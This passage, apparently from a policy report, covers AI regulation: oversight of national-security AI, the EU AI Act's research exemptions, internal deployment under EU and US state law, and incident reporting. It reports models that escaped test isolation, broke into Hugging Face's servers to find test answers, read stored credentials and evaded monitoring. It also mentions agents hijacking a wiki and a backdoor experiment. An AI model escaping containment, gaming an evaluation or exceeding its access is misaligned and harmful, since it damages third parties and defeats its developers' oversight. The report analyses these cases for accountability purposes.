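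National security AI is better described as having a parallel set of rules than as having none, but most of those rules now depend on documents that outsiders can't read. They are also easy to remove. Like the budget office's memoranda for civilian agencies, NSPM-11 creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, which is standard language in presidential directives. Some of the civilian duties, including the inventories, are harder to remove because Congress has written them into statute.

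The two regimes also differ in who learns that an agency has skipped a safeguard or used an exception.

| Rule | Who decides | Who is told | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Agency's chief AI officer | Budget office, within 30 days | A summary of each waiver |
| 2024 framework | Agency's chief AI officer | Senior officials in the executive branch | The framework, but no public list of systems |
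| NSPM-11, supplier exceptions | Agency head | Two assistants to the president, within 30 days | Nothing required |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Deputy secretary of defense | Congress, in periodic reports | The directive, but not which weapons passed review |

### Who outside the executive can check

The public can check very little about how these rules are applied. When reporters asked in 2023 which weapons had gone through the review under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon refused to discuss any particular system (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Courts can hear a case if someone has a legal right at stake and can show an injury, but a person can't show either one if she never learns that a model flagged her.

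Congress is better placed, because recent defence acts require that its defence committees receive notice of changes to the weapons directive and periodic reports on lethal autonomous weapons. Its intelligence committees can ask for classified documents. Congress also has its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office, whose April report, GAO (2026), examined AI purchases at four agencies, including the Defense Department.

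A second GAO report, in October, is the best evidence that outside verification can work. GAO found that Pentagon weapons and other projects with AI don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects surveyed included weapons for target recognition. That an outside auditor could compare practice with the guidelines and publish the result undercuts the claim that secrecy makes checking impossible, and what it found undercuts the assurance that internal rules are enough. The audit required a written standard to compare against, however, and GAO can recommend changes but not order them.

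Congress has tried to create more permanent institutions. In *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomes provisions in a recent defence act for a team to assess AI models and a steering committee on advanced AI. However, both are part of the Defense Department. LawAI points out that the steering committee has no dedicated staff or budget, and suspects that its senior members may hand the work to subordinates with less authority.

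Five senators introduced military AI bills in May and June 2026, according to Just Security. One Senate bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents and share safety testing with Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. ARI (2026) had complained that the phrase is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive containing it at any time without a vote. Enacting the phrase would prevent the Pentagon from changing it alone, but the department would still decide how much human judgment is appropriate.

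## The exemption for scientific research

The EU AI Act has two research exemptions, which people often confuse. A company or university can use either without working for a government. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research, along with their output. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service.

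Suppose a university laboratory builds a program solely to study images of tumours and uses it for years. Article 2(6) exempts the finished program from the EU AI Act. A company developing a similar program for hospitals can't rely on Article 2(6), but Article 2(8) exempts its work, even though it hopes to make money, until the program goes on sale or a hospital starts using it. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) calls Article 2(6) the scientific-use exemption and Article 2(8) the development-phase exemption.

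It is unclear how much of the development phase Article 2(8) covers. Building a large model involves planning and experiments, a main training run, and further training to improve the model's behaviour. Pistillo (2026) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that the exemption could cover all of these stages or only some. Lawyers also disagree about whether a company's own use of a system ends the exemption.

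### Built for research and used for research

Article 2(6) has two conditions, and a system must meet both. The examples below come from Meszaros and colleagues.

| System | Built for | Used for | Exempt under Article 2(6)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| University program that analyses cancer images in a laboratory | Research | Research | Yes |
| Hospital research unit's program for detecting lung cancer | Diagnosis | Routine patient care | No |
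| Commercial diagnostic tool that a university buys for its studies | Diagnosis | Research | No |
| Melanoma detector whose developers switch to pure research midway | Diagnosis, then research | Research | Unclear |

The third result adds little work for anyone, because the seller already has to comply for its paying customers. It still looks odd, because the university's studies put no patient at risk. The University of Girona's *Artificial intelligence applied to university research and Investigation* also advises researchers that tools already on the market don't qualify.

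Meszaros and colleagues also ask whether a research system that later proves commercially valuable loses its exemption retroactively. The answer isn't in the text. It would be more natural for the duties to start with the new use, as they do when a military system is put to civilian use.

### Testing outside the laboratory

Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", meaning temporary tests of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. For example, a hospital might test a diagnostic system for six months with its patients' consent and the authorities' approval. A developer testing a high-risk system this way must either follow the Act's conditions, which include a testing plan, or join a regulatory sandbox (a trial programme under a regulator's supervision).

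The Act defines real-world testing but not "real world conditions", and Meszaros and colleagues describe a case where this omission matters. A device in a hospital room records conversations between doctors and patients and sends them to the developer's laboratory, where a program attempts diagnoses that no doctor sees. Meszaros and colleagues think this may still be real-world testing, because the program is performing the task its developers designed it for. Checking only that the device can handle background noise would probably still count as ordinary development.

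The definition depends on the system's intended purpose, not on whether anyone acts on the output, so its wording weighs against placing a silent program in the development phase. One could argue that the program belongs there because it can't mislead a doctor, and that data protection law can deal with the recordings.

### What counts as scientific research

The Act defines neither scientific research nor product-oriented research; Recital 25 only contrasts them. Product-oriented research is temporarily exempt under Article 2(8). According to the text in the AI Act Explorer, any other system that may be used for research remains subject to the Act unless it was developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

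Pistillo looks for definitions in REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, which also separates the two kinds of research. Under REACH, scientific research means experimentation, analysis or research "carried out under controlled conditions" with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research means scientific development related to a product or the further development of a substance, and it can take place in a pilot plant or full-scale production.

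The European Chemicals Agency considers conditions "controlled" if procedures are in place to minimise or control the exposure of people and the environment. For example, a laboratory might collect the waste and let only qualified staff handle the substance.

Pistillo draws two tests from these definitions. The scale test is whether the work stays in a controlled, laboratory-sized setting, and the purpose test is whether it aims at something other than improving AI capabilities, products or the training process.

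The purpose test is close to what Recital 25 already implies. The scale test adds more but is harder to apply to AI, because a one-tonne limit restricts how much of a substance can escape, whereas a single stolen copy of a model can be duplicated thousands of times. Pistillo proposes no equivalent figure for AI. "Controlled conditions" has a more obvious counterpart, such as a closed network with a short list of users.

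Pistillo raises other difficulties. Large projects aren't always product development: the Large Hadron Collider is plainly science, and the paper announcing the Higgs boson had around 3,000 authors. Purpose is also hard to determine, because a new learning method may be pure theory one year and the basis of a commercial model the next. The chemicals guidance also counts routine quality control at laboratory scale as scientific research. Companies do that every day to check their products, so adopting the full chemicals definition would exempt some work that Recital 25 seems to treat as product-oriented.

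The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, suggests a much broader reading of "scientific research". Its Recital 159 includes applied research, privately funded research, and "technological development and demonstration". Pistillo notes that the legal scholar Michèle Finck has drawn this parallel. A corporate laboratory would qualify for the exemption far more easily on this reading.

But the GDPR relaxes only some of its duties for researchers, while Article 2(6) removes all of the AI Act's, so a broad definition of research would lift more duties under the AI Act. "Technological development" is also hard to reconcile with a recital that separates science from product work. The part about private funding fits better, because a company can pay for pure science and a university can develop a product.

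EU copyright law instead uses a test based on the type of organisation. Its definition of a research organisation broadly covers universities and other non-profit or public-interest bodies, provided that no company controlling them gets preferential access to the results. *What Is a ‘Research Organisation’ and Why It Matters* (Quintais, 2025) connects that definition to AI research. A similar test in the AI Act would be easier to apply than one based on purpose, but it would exclude company scientists doing pure research and exempt a university team building a product.

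### Too loose or too fragile

Some scholars fear that companies will exploit the research exemption, while others fear that scientists can't depend on it. According to Aalborg University's *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), Liane Colonna, a law professor at Stockholm University, criticised the draft Act for ignoring how much modern research combines different disciplines, and public bodies with private ones. In the title of her paper, Colonna asked whether the exemption was a mechanism for "regulatory arbitrage", which means arranging one's affairs to fall under lighter rules.

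Wernick and Meding (2025), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, report that Finck considers the exemption precarious and wants the EU to revise the Act or issue an authoritative interpretation. Kostov (2026) similarly suggests that the words "sole purpose" may protect scientific freedom too little, even though the Act excludes qualifying research entirely.

Both worries are reasonable, because vague wording helps a company with good lawyers and deters a cautious laboratory. Funding rules make the problem worse. Meszaros and colleagues point out that some public funders only give money to scientists who have a corporate partner, even for projects with no clear use outside the laboratory. The partner may have a product in mind when the scientists don't, and it is unclear whose purpose counts.

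### Four cases at the boundary

A small model that researchers train to misbehave passes both of Pistillo's tests. In one experiment, researchers trained models with hidden "backdoors" that made them misbehave in response to a particular trigger, then checked whether safety training would remove the behaviour. The work was contained, sought evidence about a danger and produced nothing to sell. The exemption makes little difference for small models, though, because they are rarely general-purpose or high-risk, so few duties would apply to them anyway. It would matter for a similar experiment on one of the largest models. Whether the exemption applies in that case may depend on whether "laboratory scale" refers to the size of the model or to how well the laboratory contains it.

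Interpretability research, which studies how a model computes its answers, usually qualifies too. Pistillo counts one OpenAI study as science, for example. In it, OpenAI trained models with an architecture similar to GPT-2, an old and weak language model, and forced most of their weights to zero so that the internal computations were easier to untangle.

The research exemption does not apply if the team studies the company's newest commercial model, because the company built that model to sell. This rarely creates extra work, since Article 2(8) covers the study before release and the company has a provider's duties after release anyway. If the company then builds the team's methods into a monitoring tool for its chatbot, that tool is not solely for research.

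The exemption is harder to apply when a purpose-built research system contains a general model. Suppose a university uses a commercial language model to build an assistant that plans chemistry experiments. The assistant exists only for science, but the model has other uses. Pistillo points out that Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", so one could be exempt without the other. The university's assistant would fall outside the Act, while the company that provides the model would keep its duties for it. Another chapter of the same legal commentary takes a different view.

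Pistillo's reading gives a sensible result because the company is best placed to document the model and the university decides what the assistant may do. It also limits what a developer could gain by wrapping its own unreleased model in a "research" interface, since only the wrapper would qualify for the exemption.

Recital 109 seems broader than the article, because it exempts people from the duties of model providers if they "develop or use" general-purpose models for scientific research. Read literally, it might cover anyone who uses a model for science, whatever its developer built it for. Pistillo argues that a recital can't override the article.

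An agent that speeds up commercial model training is the easiest of the four to classify. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve has made Google's data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the Gemini models that AlphaEvolve itself uses. Under Pistillo's purpose test, this work is product-oriented, and it takes place at production scale. Such an agent fails the "sole purpose" condition even if it also discovers algorithms of scientific interest, because research is then only one of its purposes.

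Article 2(8) covers the development of such an agent, but not the agent once it is in service. Google does not appear to have claimed either exemption for AlphaEvolve.

### How a company could misuse the label

Article 2(6) does not require scientists to publish their research, and those who do may even lose the exemption. Wernick and Meding read the provision as covering only systems and models that are put into service, not those placed on the market. If they are right, a university that posts its system for anyone to download may lose the exemption, while a company that keeps an identical system secret may keep it. That would be a strange result for a rule meant to protect science, because publication lets other scientists find mistakes.

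Secrecy also makes false claims to the research exemption hard to detect. Constantino and van der Linden imagine an organisation that uses a risk model internally to decide whom to investigate, and calls this research because it wants to see what happens. They ask how the people harmed would ever find out. This would breach the Act, because an organisation that acts on the model's results is not using it solely for research. But the organisation files nothing when it relies on Article 2(6), so a regulator would probably need an insider to report the breach.

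Meszaros and colleagues list other possible workarounds. A Belgian company could hire an Indian one to test its model on patients in India. A developer could feed live hospital data into what it calls a simulation, or divide a diagnostic system into three parts and seek approval to test only one of them on patients. They present these as hypothetical and say that any affecting people in the EU would probably violate the Act.

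None of these works documents a company using the research exemption to escape the AI Act. The precedents come from other fields, such as Japan's research whaling. Yew and colleagues note that several defendants in American patent cases tried and failed to defend money-making activities as experimental use.

The use of research data in products is better documented. LAION, a German non-profit, compiled a huge public dataset of links to captioned images, which Stability AI used to train its image generator, Stable Diffusion. A photographer sued LAION for copyright infringement, but a Hamburg court held that LAION was a research organisation and could rely on copyright law's exception for research. Kangxin's *Copyright exceptions and fair use defences for AI training* criticises the court for equating the automated analysis of texts and images with AI training. It also warns that commercial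 developers might start exploring partnerships with research organisations to benefit from the exception.

The LAION case suggests a gap in copyright law more than in the AI Act. The Act does not regulate datasets by themselves, but a company that trains a general-purpose model on one must still publish a summary of its training data when it places the model on the EU market.

Something similar could happen under the AI Act with synthetic data, because Article 2(6) also exempts the output of research systems. A laboratory's exempt system might generate millions of examples that a company later uses to train a product. The Act would cover the product but not the system that generated its training data. If the laboratory planned this from the start, the system never had a purely scientific purpose. But if the company had the idea later, it is hard to identify a rule that anyone broke.

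### The scientists' reply

Scientists answer that an exemption too narrow to use is the bigger danger. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks throughout its life, document its data, and maintain its accuracy and security. A company can assign staff to this, but a doctoral student who publishes a system and then changes jobs can't. Wernick and Meding argue that researchers lack the time, money and expertise to comply. The major machine learning conferences nevertheless encourage researchers to publish their code and models, and the ethics rules of ICML, one of the largest, require compliance with the AI Act.

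Whether a free download triggers the Act depends largely on the phrase "in the course of a commercial activity". Supplying a system for free can count as placing it on the market, but only if the developer does so as part of a commercial activity. Under EU guidance on product law, this depends on how regularly someone supplies products, what kind of supplier they are and what they intend. Occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists are excluded. Wernick and Meding think "commercial" should include professional activity in general. They argue that public bodies would otherwise escape a law that lists many public-sector uses as high-risk.

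A narrow reading of "commercial" would not let public bodies avoid the Act. A public body that builds a high-risk system for its own use can come under the Act by putting it into service, which requires no commercial activity, and one that buys a system has the duties of a deployer. A laboratory that posts a system once, alongside a paper, has a good case that it has placed nothing on the market, but that case is weaker if the laboratory regularly supplies an industrial partner.

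Wernick and Meding suggest that, as a precaution, scientists could publish only a model's weights, because the high-risk duties apply to systems, or state that the release is for research only. They admit that neither offers much certainty. A research-only restriction would also prevent a general-purpose model from counting as open source under the Act, so its provider would lose the partial exemption for open-source models.

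The amount of research the Act will discourage is hard to estimate. Wernick and Meding put the probability that it influences research above 50 percent, by analogy with the difficulties the GDPR caused for medical studies. This figure is their own judgement, and "influences" could mean anything from an extra form to an abandoned project. They concede that regulators are unlikely to pursue universities first, but still expect university lawyers to advise against publishing. Meszaros and colleagues add that strict enforcement could push research into countries with looser rules, or leave commercial firms to replace free tools for disease prediction and disaster response.

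Clearer guidance would help with much of this. The European Commission planned a range of guidance for 2026, and researchers and companies asked it to explain the research exemptions in more detail. In its late-2025 proposal to amend the Act, the Commission accepted that the exemptions needed guidelines, though mainly because of medical AI. Wernick and Meding want scientists who fall under the Act to get the same concessions as small companies. They agree with Colonna that any relief for academic publishing should not let commercial developers escape their duties.

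### Universities in New York and California

New York's RAISE Act bases its research exemption on the type of institution, which avoids having to define science. As signed in December 2025, it exempts accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they engage in academic research. California's SB 53 has no such exemption, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*.

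The difference is mostly theoretical for now, because hardly any university could afford to train a model large enough for either law to apply. If a private university in California did train one, it might face the heaviest duties, since a university with a teaching hospital can easily exceed the revenue threshold for them. Whatever its revenue, it would have to publish a transparency report when it released the model.

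New York's exemption is easier to check than the EU's, since anyone can look up whether a university is accredited. It does not cover independent non-profit institutes or company scientists doing the same research. It could also lead to disputes about partnerships, for example over how far the work is academic when a company has paid a university to train a very large model and hopes to use the results.

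## Internal deployment under EU and US law

Internal deployment means making a model or system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. AI companies are usually the first users of their own models, and some models never have any other users. Internal deployment goes beyond development because the system is already doing useful work, such as writing the company's software or running its experiments. Laws in California and New York explicitly address it. The EU's AI Act does not mention it by name, and Pistillo calls the Act's coverage of internal deployment one of the most challenging questions about the Act.

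### How internal use differs from release

Customers reach a model through an interface that limits and records what they do, while employees often have much more freedom. According to Kwon and Casper, employees may be able to rewrite a system's standing instructions or connect it to other tools. An employee could cause harm with such a system deliberately, out of a grudge, or accidentally, through a badly written prompt. Employees may also be using a helpful-only version of the model.

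Companies have good reasons for these differences. They know who their employees are and can revoke access. A safety team also can't measure how dangerous a model is if the model refuses every dangerous request. But faults are harder to notice without outside users to report them.

METR's risk report for February and March 2026, which Pistillo quotes, estimated that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones on average. Individual models can stay internal for longer. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it in 2023, and some research models are never released.

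Companies normally report to California on internal risk every three months, so a company could start using a model, rely on it heavily and release it to the public two months later, all between two reports.

### How the AI Act could reach an internal model

Suppose an American company builds a coding agent from its best unreleased model and gives it to engineers in its Dublin office. The argument that the AI Act applies, as Pistillo sets it out, has four steps:

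1. The Act covers providers that put AI systems into service in the EU, wherever the provider is based.
2. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". The company did this when it gave the agent to its Dublin engineers, so the Act covers the agent.
3. The Act's duties for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models depend on placing a model on the market. Article 2 mentions putting into service only for systems, so the second step does not bring in the model inside the agent.
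4. Recital 97 fills the gap. If a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".

If all four steps hold, the duties for GPAI models apply to a model that no customer has ever used. The last step matters most in practice because a coding agent is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so covering the agent alone would impose almost no duties on the company. Covering the model as well could add the systemic-risk duties, which include evaluations, protection against theft and incident reports.

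Pistillo argues that this reasoning would apply to all but a few internal models, because a model needs tools, permissions and computing resources to do useful work, and adding them turns it into a system. If the argument fails, he notes, the Act would oddly cover an internal tool built on a narrow model but not one built on a more capable general model. He concedes that this might be consistent with the legislators' choice to give GPAI providers lighter duties.

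A shorter argument does not need Recital 97. It relies on the phrase "in the course of a commercial activity", which limits what counts as placing a model on the market. An EU regulation on deforestation defines the same phrase to include goods that a trader uses in its own business. If the AI Act followed that definition, using a model in-house could count as placing it on the market. Pistillo finds this argument less persuasive because it would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

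Both routes depend on a connection to the EU. If only engineers in San Francisco use the agent, the company has not supplied it for its own use in the Union. The Act also has a rule on foreign systems whose output is used in the EU. This rule might cover research results the company sends to Dublin, but it refers to systems, not models. A company could therefore weaken the case against it by keeping its internal agents away from its European staff.

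### The texts against coverage

Article 3(63)'s definition of a GPAI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The company could argue that its engineers use the agent to develop new models, so the model inside it is not legally a GPAI model.

Recital 97 repeats this exclusion but limits it to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. On that wording, a model that also drafts contracts for the legal department would not qualify. The exclusion is also circular when combined with the fourth step above. It ends when the company places the model on the market, which under Recital 97 happens when it puts the agent into service. A court would have to decide which rule to apply first.

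Another sentence in Recital 97 is a more serious obstacle. It says that, in any case, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties, as long as the use does not affect people's rights.

Under these conditions, a model that summarises staff meetings would probably be exempt. A model that screens job applicants would not be, because it affects their rights. A model that maintains a public chatbot's code probably would not be exempt either, because the chatbot depends on it.

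The most important internal use, research on the next model, is much harder to classify. The company could say that the agent was not essential because its researchers would have built the next model anyway, only more slowly. A regulator could answer that the company now plans its research around the agent and could not release its products on schedule without it. The recital doesn't define "essential". Pistillo mentions the clause only in a footnote.

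The rule on built-in models and the exception for internal processes appear only in Recital 97, which isn't binding, and this weakens arguments that rely on either. A company could argue that the binding text deliberately leaves out "putting into service" for models, and a regulator could reply that the recital merely explains what "placing on the market" means.

The case that the EU AI Act applies seems strong when European staff use an agent every day to build or maintain a commercial product. It is weak when a company only tests a model, because Article 2(8) excludes testing before a system goes into service.

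### What remains open in the EU

No authority has settled the question. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of an earlier version of Pistillo's analysis, calls it open but finds the argument from Recital 97 more persuasive. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that the Act doesn't cover a model kept in-house.

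The Commission's guidelines for GPAI providers treat internal use of a model as placing it on the market unless that use meets both of Recital 97's conditions. The AI Office does not appear to have stated publicly whether using a model only to speed up a company's research meets them.

The dispute matters less for a model that the company plans to sell in the EU. According to the code of practice, providers of models with systemic risk have to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including during development. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. It also requires a provider's report on a model to describe how the provider has used it to develop or evaluate other models. But the report is due only when the provider places the model on the market, so a company that never releases a model may never have to write one.

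### State laws and a federal bill

American legislators dealt with internal use more directly. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its developer's oversight. Illinois's SB 315 is similar. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in the Senate in September 2025, takes a different approach.

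| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "deploy" | Make available to a third party | Same | Probably the same | Release or give access outside the developer's custody |
| Reports on internal use | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Same | Probably the same | No regular reports; code, data and weights on request |
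| Deadline for critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | None apparent |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 | Energy Department evaluations |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts January 2027 | Starts January 2027; frameworks from 2028 | Apparently not passed |

Internal use triggers no public transparency report because the states' definition of "deploy" excludes it, even when a company gives a model to its entire staff. All three states shorten the deadline for reporting an incident to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

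A developer in California or New York must also review its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. For example, twenty researchers letting a model run experiments every night is probably riskier than two thousand employees each asking a second model one question a week, even though it involves far fewer users.

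Kwon and Casper treat this as a critical ambiguity because a company can't be sure when development has become regulated use. The ambiguity may matter less than they suggest, since the word determines when one review happens, while the duty to send summaries of internal risk comes from a separate provision.

METR explains that Illinois's yearly audits will cover whether a company followed the required procedures, including its own framework, but not whether its models are safe. If the framework requires tests on internal models, the auditor should be able to find out whether the company ran them. The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but it can require the auditor to read them on its premises.

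New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state, which California does not. In Illinois, a developer can be penalized $1,000 a day for operating a frontier model without a current statement. Officials can learn from these filings which companies the law covers, but not which models a company has in-house.

Officials may therefore depend on employees to tell them. California protects staff who work on safety risks if they report a serious danger, and all employees if they report a breach of the law. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent in New York's act. Illinois may go further than California. One of its provisions doesn't specify who must receive the report, so METR thinks it may even protect someone who goes to the press.

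The federal bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to give the Energy Department their code, training data and weights on request. This duty would arguably cover a company that used its system only for its own research. However, the bill's ban on deploying a system without complying would not affect such a company, because the system never leaves its custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a powerful internal system in breach of the bill for years without being detected, unless an employee disclosed the breach or the company released the system.

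### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper sort the weaknesses in these laws into three gaps. One is scope ambiguity, where it is unclear whether a law covers internal use or when that coverage begins. The arguments over Recital 97 and the word "extensively" are examples.

Reports can also fail to keep up with changes to internal models. Companies release a public model in distinct versions, partly because customers need it to be stable, but they can change an internal one every day. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that changes daily between quarterly reports. Staff can also copy the system and adapt each copy to a different job, so one assessment may end up being used for several different systems.

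To address this, the EU's code of practice ties reassessment to events instead of dates. A provider must update its report if, for example, new tools or more computing power at the time of use materially change what the model can do. But the provider decides whether a change is material, and it can judge each change separately.

Companies can reasonably argue that few regulators could read a report on every day's changes, and that staff who had to write these reports would have less time for testing. State law also puts some pressure on companies. A company must publish its criteria in its framework, which would expose very lax ones, and it can be fined for not following them. But outsiders can't see how the company applies its criteria to a particular week of changes.

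The last gap is information asymmetry. A regulator can usually demand documents only from companies the law covers. To determine whether a company is covered, the regulator may first need to know how large its models are and how it uses them, and only the company has this information. For a model that stays in-house, the AI Office mainly receives the company's framework, a high-level description of its procedures, and any incident reports.

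Despite this gap, regulators have some power over the best-known developers, because those companies already sell models that the laws cover. It is harder for regulators to find out which other models those companies have and what they are doing with them.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and had meant to keep them isolated from the internet. The models got around the isolation controls and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also gained access to parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

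OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal-only research model about the same size as its GPT-5.6 Sol model. In its technical report, quoted by Andrš, OpenAI says the research model had "the broadest confirmed role in the incident". GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices models reaching the internet without permission |
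| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an outage, then resumes testing |
| 10–12 July | The models break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its own models |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |

Constantin (2026) describes the June alert in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, and adds that the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, the models read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

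The incident is strong evidence that an unreleased model can harm companies other than the one that built it. OpenAI had not released the research model, yet the model's actions damaged another company's security. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion three days before the alert that led OpenAI to trace it to its own models.

OpenAI's account also suggests that the internal setting made the incident more likely. For these tests, OpenAI had not applied the instructions and controls that restrain its models in public products. When it later repeated the same kind of test with ChatGPT's normal setup, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by more than a factor of 100 in some cases. OpenAI had left the controls off to learn what the models could do and what safeguards they would need. But testing how well a model can attack computers requires stronger barriers around the test environment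 when the model has fewer restraints.

Better monitoring might have stopped the intrusion. OpenAI had software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not using it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. This estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI's investigators had improved the software to detect the kinds of behaviour they found.

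Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that recognising bad behaviour in one record afterwards is much easier than picking it out of millions of records as they appear. An alert is also useful only if someone acts on it, and in June the staff on call let the test continue.

OpenAI has since required this monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It expects staff to pause the work after the most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

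Outsiders know about these failures mostly because OpenAI described them. The company also asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. But it limited their review to 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the break-in but not the missed warnings in May and June, which matter most for judging how well the company supervises its internal models.

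There have been other incidents of this kind. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that one of Google's Gemini models got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, and that Anthropic disclosed similar incidents.

### Which reporting duties applied

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a company whose model poses systemic risk must tell the AI Office about any serious incident "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. These duties already applied in July, but the Commission could not fine providers for breaking them until 2 August.

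Legal commentators disagree about whether this incident triggered them. Küsters thinks it probably did not, because the Act excludes pre-release testing and Article 55 applies to models on the market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, takes the opposite view, but warns that future incidents may not be reportable.

For the research model alone, Küsters seems to have the better argument. OpenAI's account describes the model in training and testing, not in everyday use by staff. Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market only once the company puts a system containing it into service, and testing does not obviously count as putting it into service. Kwon and Casper note that the code requires incident reports throughout a model's life, even if the company never releases it, but that the code applies only to models the Act already covers.

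GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement could make the break-in reportable. If that model was already on the EU market, OpenAI had an Article 55 duty for it, and the duty could cover what the model did in an internal test. Reporting would then depend on whether a marketed model happened to be involved. The same break-in by the research model alone might not have been reportable, although the danger to Hugging Face would have been almost the same.

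California's law was also in force. If the research model was large enough for the law to cover it, OpenAI had 15 days to report any "critical safety incident". According to METR's summary, the term covers catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries from loss of control or stolen weights, and a model's deceptive subversion of its developer's controls. There were no reported deaths or injuries, so the last category is the closest fit. The models got around OpenAI's controls, but whether they did so by deception is debatable. New York's and Illinois's laws had not yet taken effect, and the federal bill had not become law.

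OpenAI's published summary mentions notifying Hugging Face and the public, but no regulator. The company may still have filed a report with one, since such reports can be confidential.

OpenAI did report a separate incident to the Commission, in which its agents took over a disused German wiki and posted about 18,000 messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the incident. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission confirmed the report in September but would not say when it had arrived, and nobody has explained which duty OpenAI was fulfilling. The code's deadlines depend on the harm caused, so it is unclear which one applies when a model escapes control without causing measurable damage.

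Küsters recommends that the Commission clarify how companies should report serious incidents that occur in testing before release. He compares this to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as passenger flights.

### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the duties of GPAI providers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, reports that supervision had been very cooperative until then. Judging by the requests, the Office now seems to expect companies to have worked out whether their models are general-purpose or pose systemic risk, and to have their documentation ready. It expects companies that have not signed the code of practice to comply in another way.

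Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, which includes the duty to report serious incidents. It isn't public whether the Office asked about models used only internally. The Office could reasonably ask OpenAI about such models, since OpenAI is a provider because of the models it sells, but OpenAI could still dispute that the Act's duties apply to a research model it never released.

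The Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on GPAI models. The whistleblower channel is more useful for internal models, because those companies rarely see what a developer's own researchers are running.

By October the dispute over laboratory incidents had become a test of the new powers, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission knew to ask about the Hugging Face intrusion at least partly because both companies involved had made it public.

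## What AI companies' own policies cover and leave out

Besides their frontier safety frameworks, AI companies write usage policies that restrict how customers may use a model. The companies largely decide which contexts each document covers. Regulators can enforce parts of the frameworks, but a usage policy binds a customer only through the customer's contract with the company.

### Internal use in the frameworks

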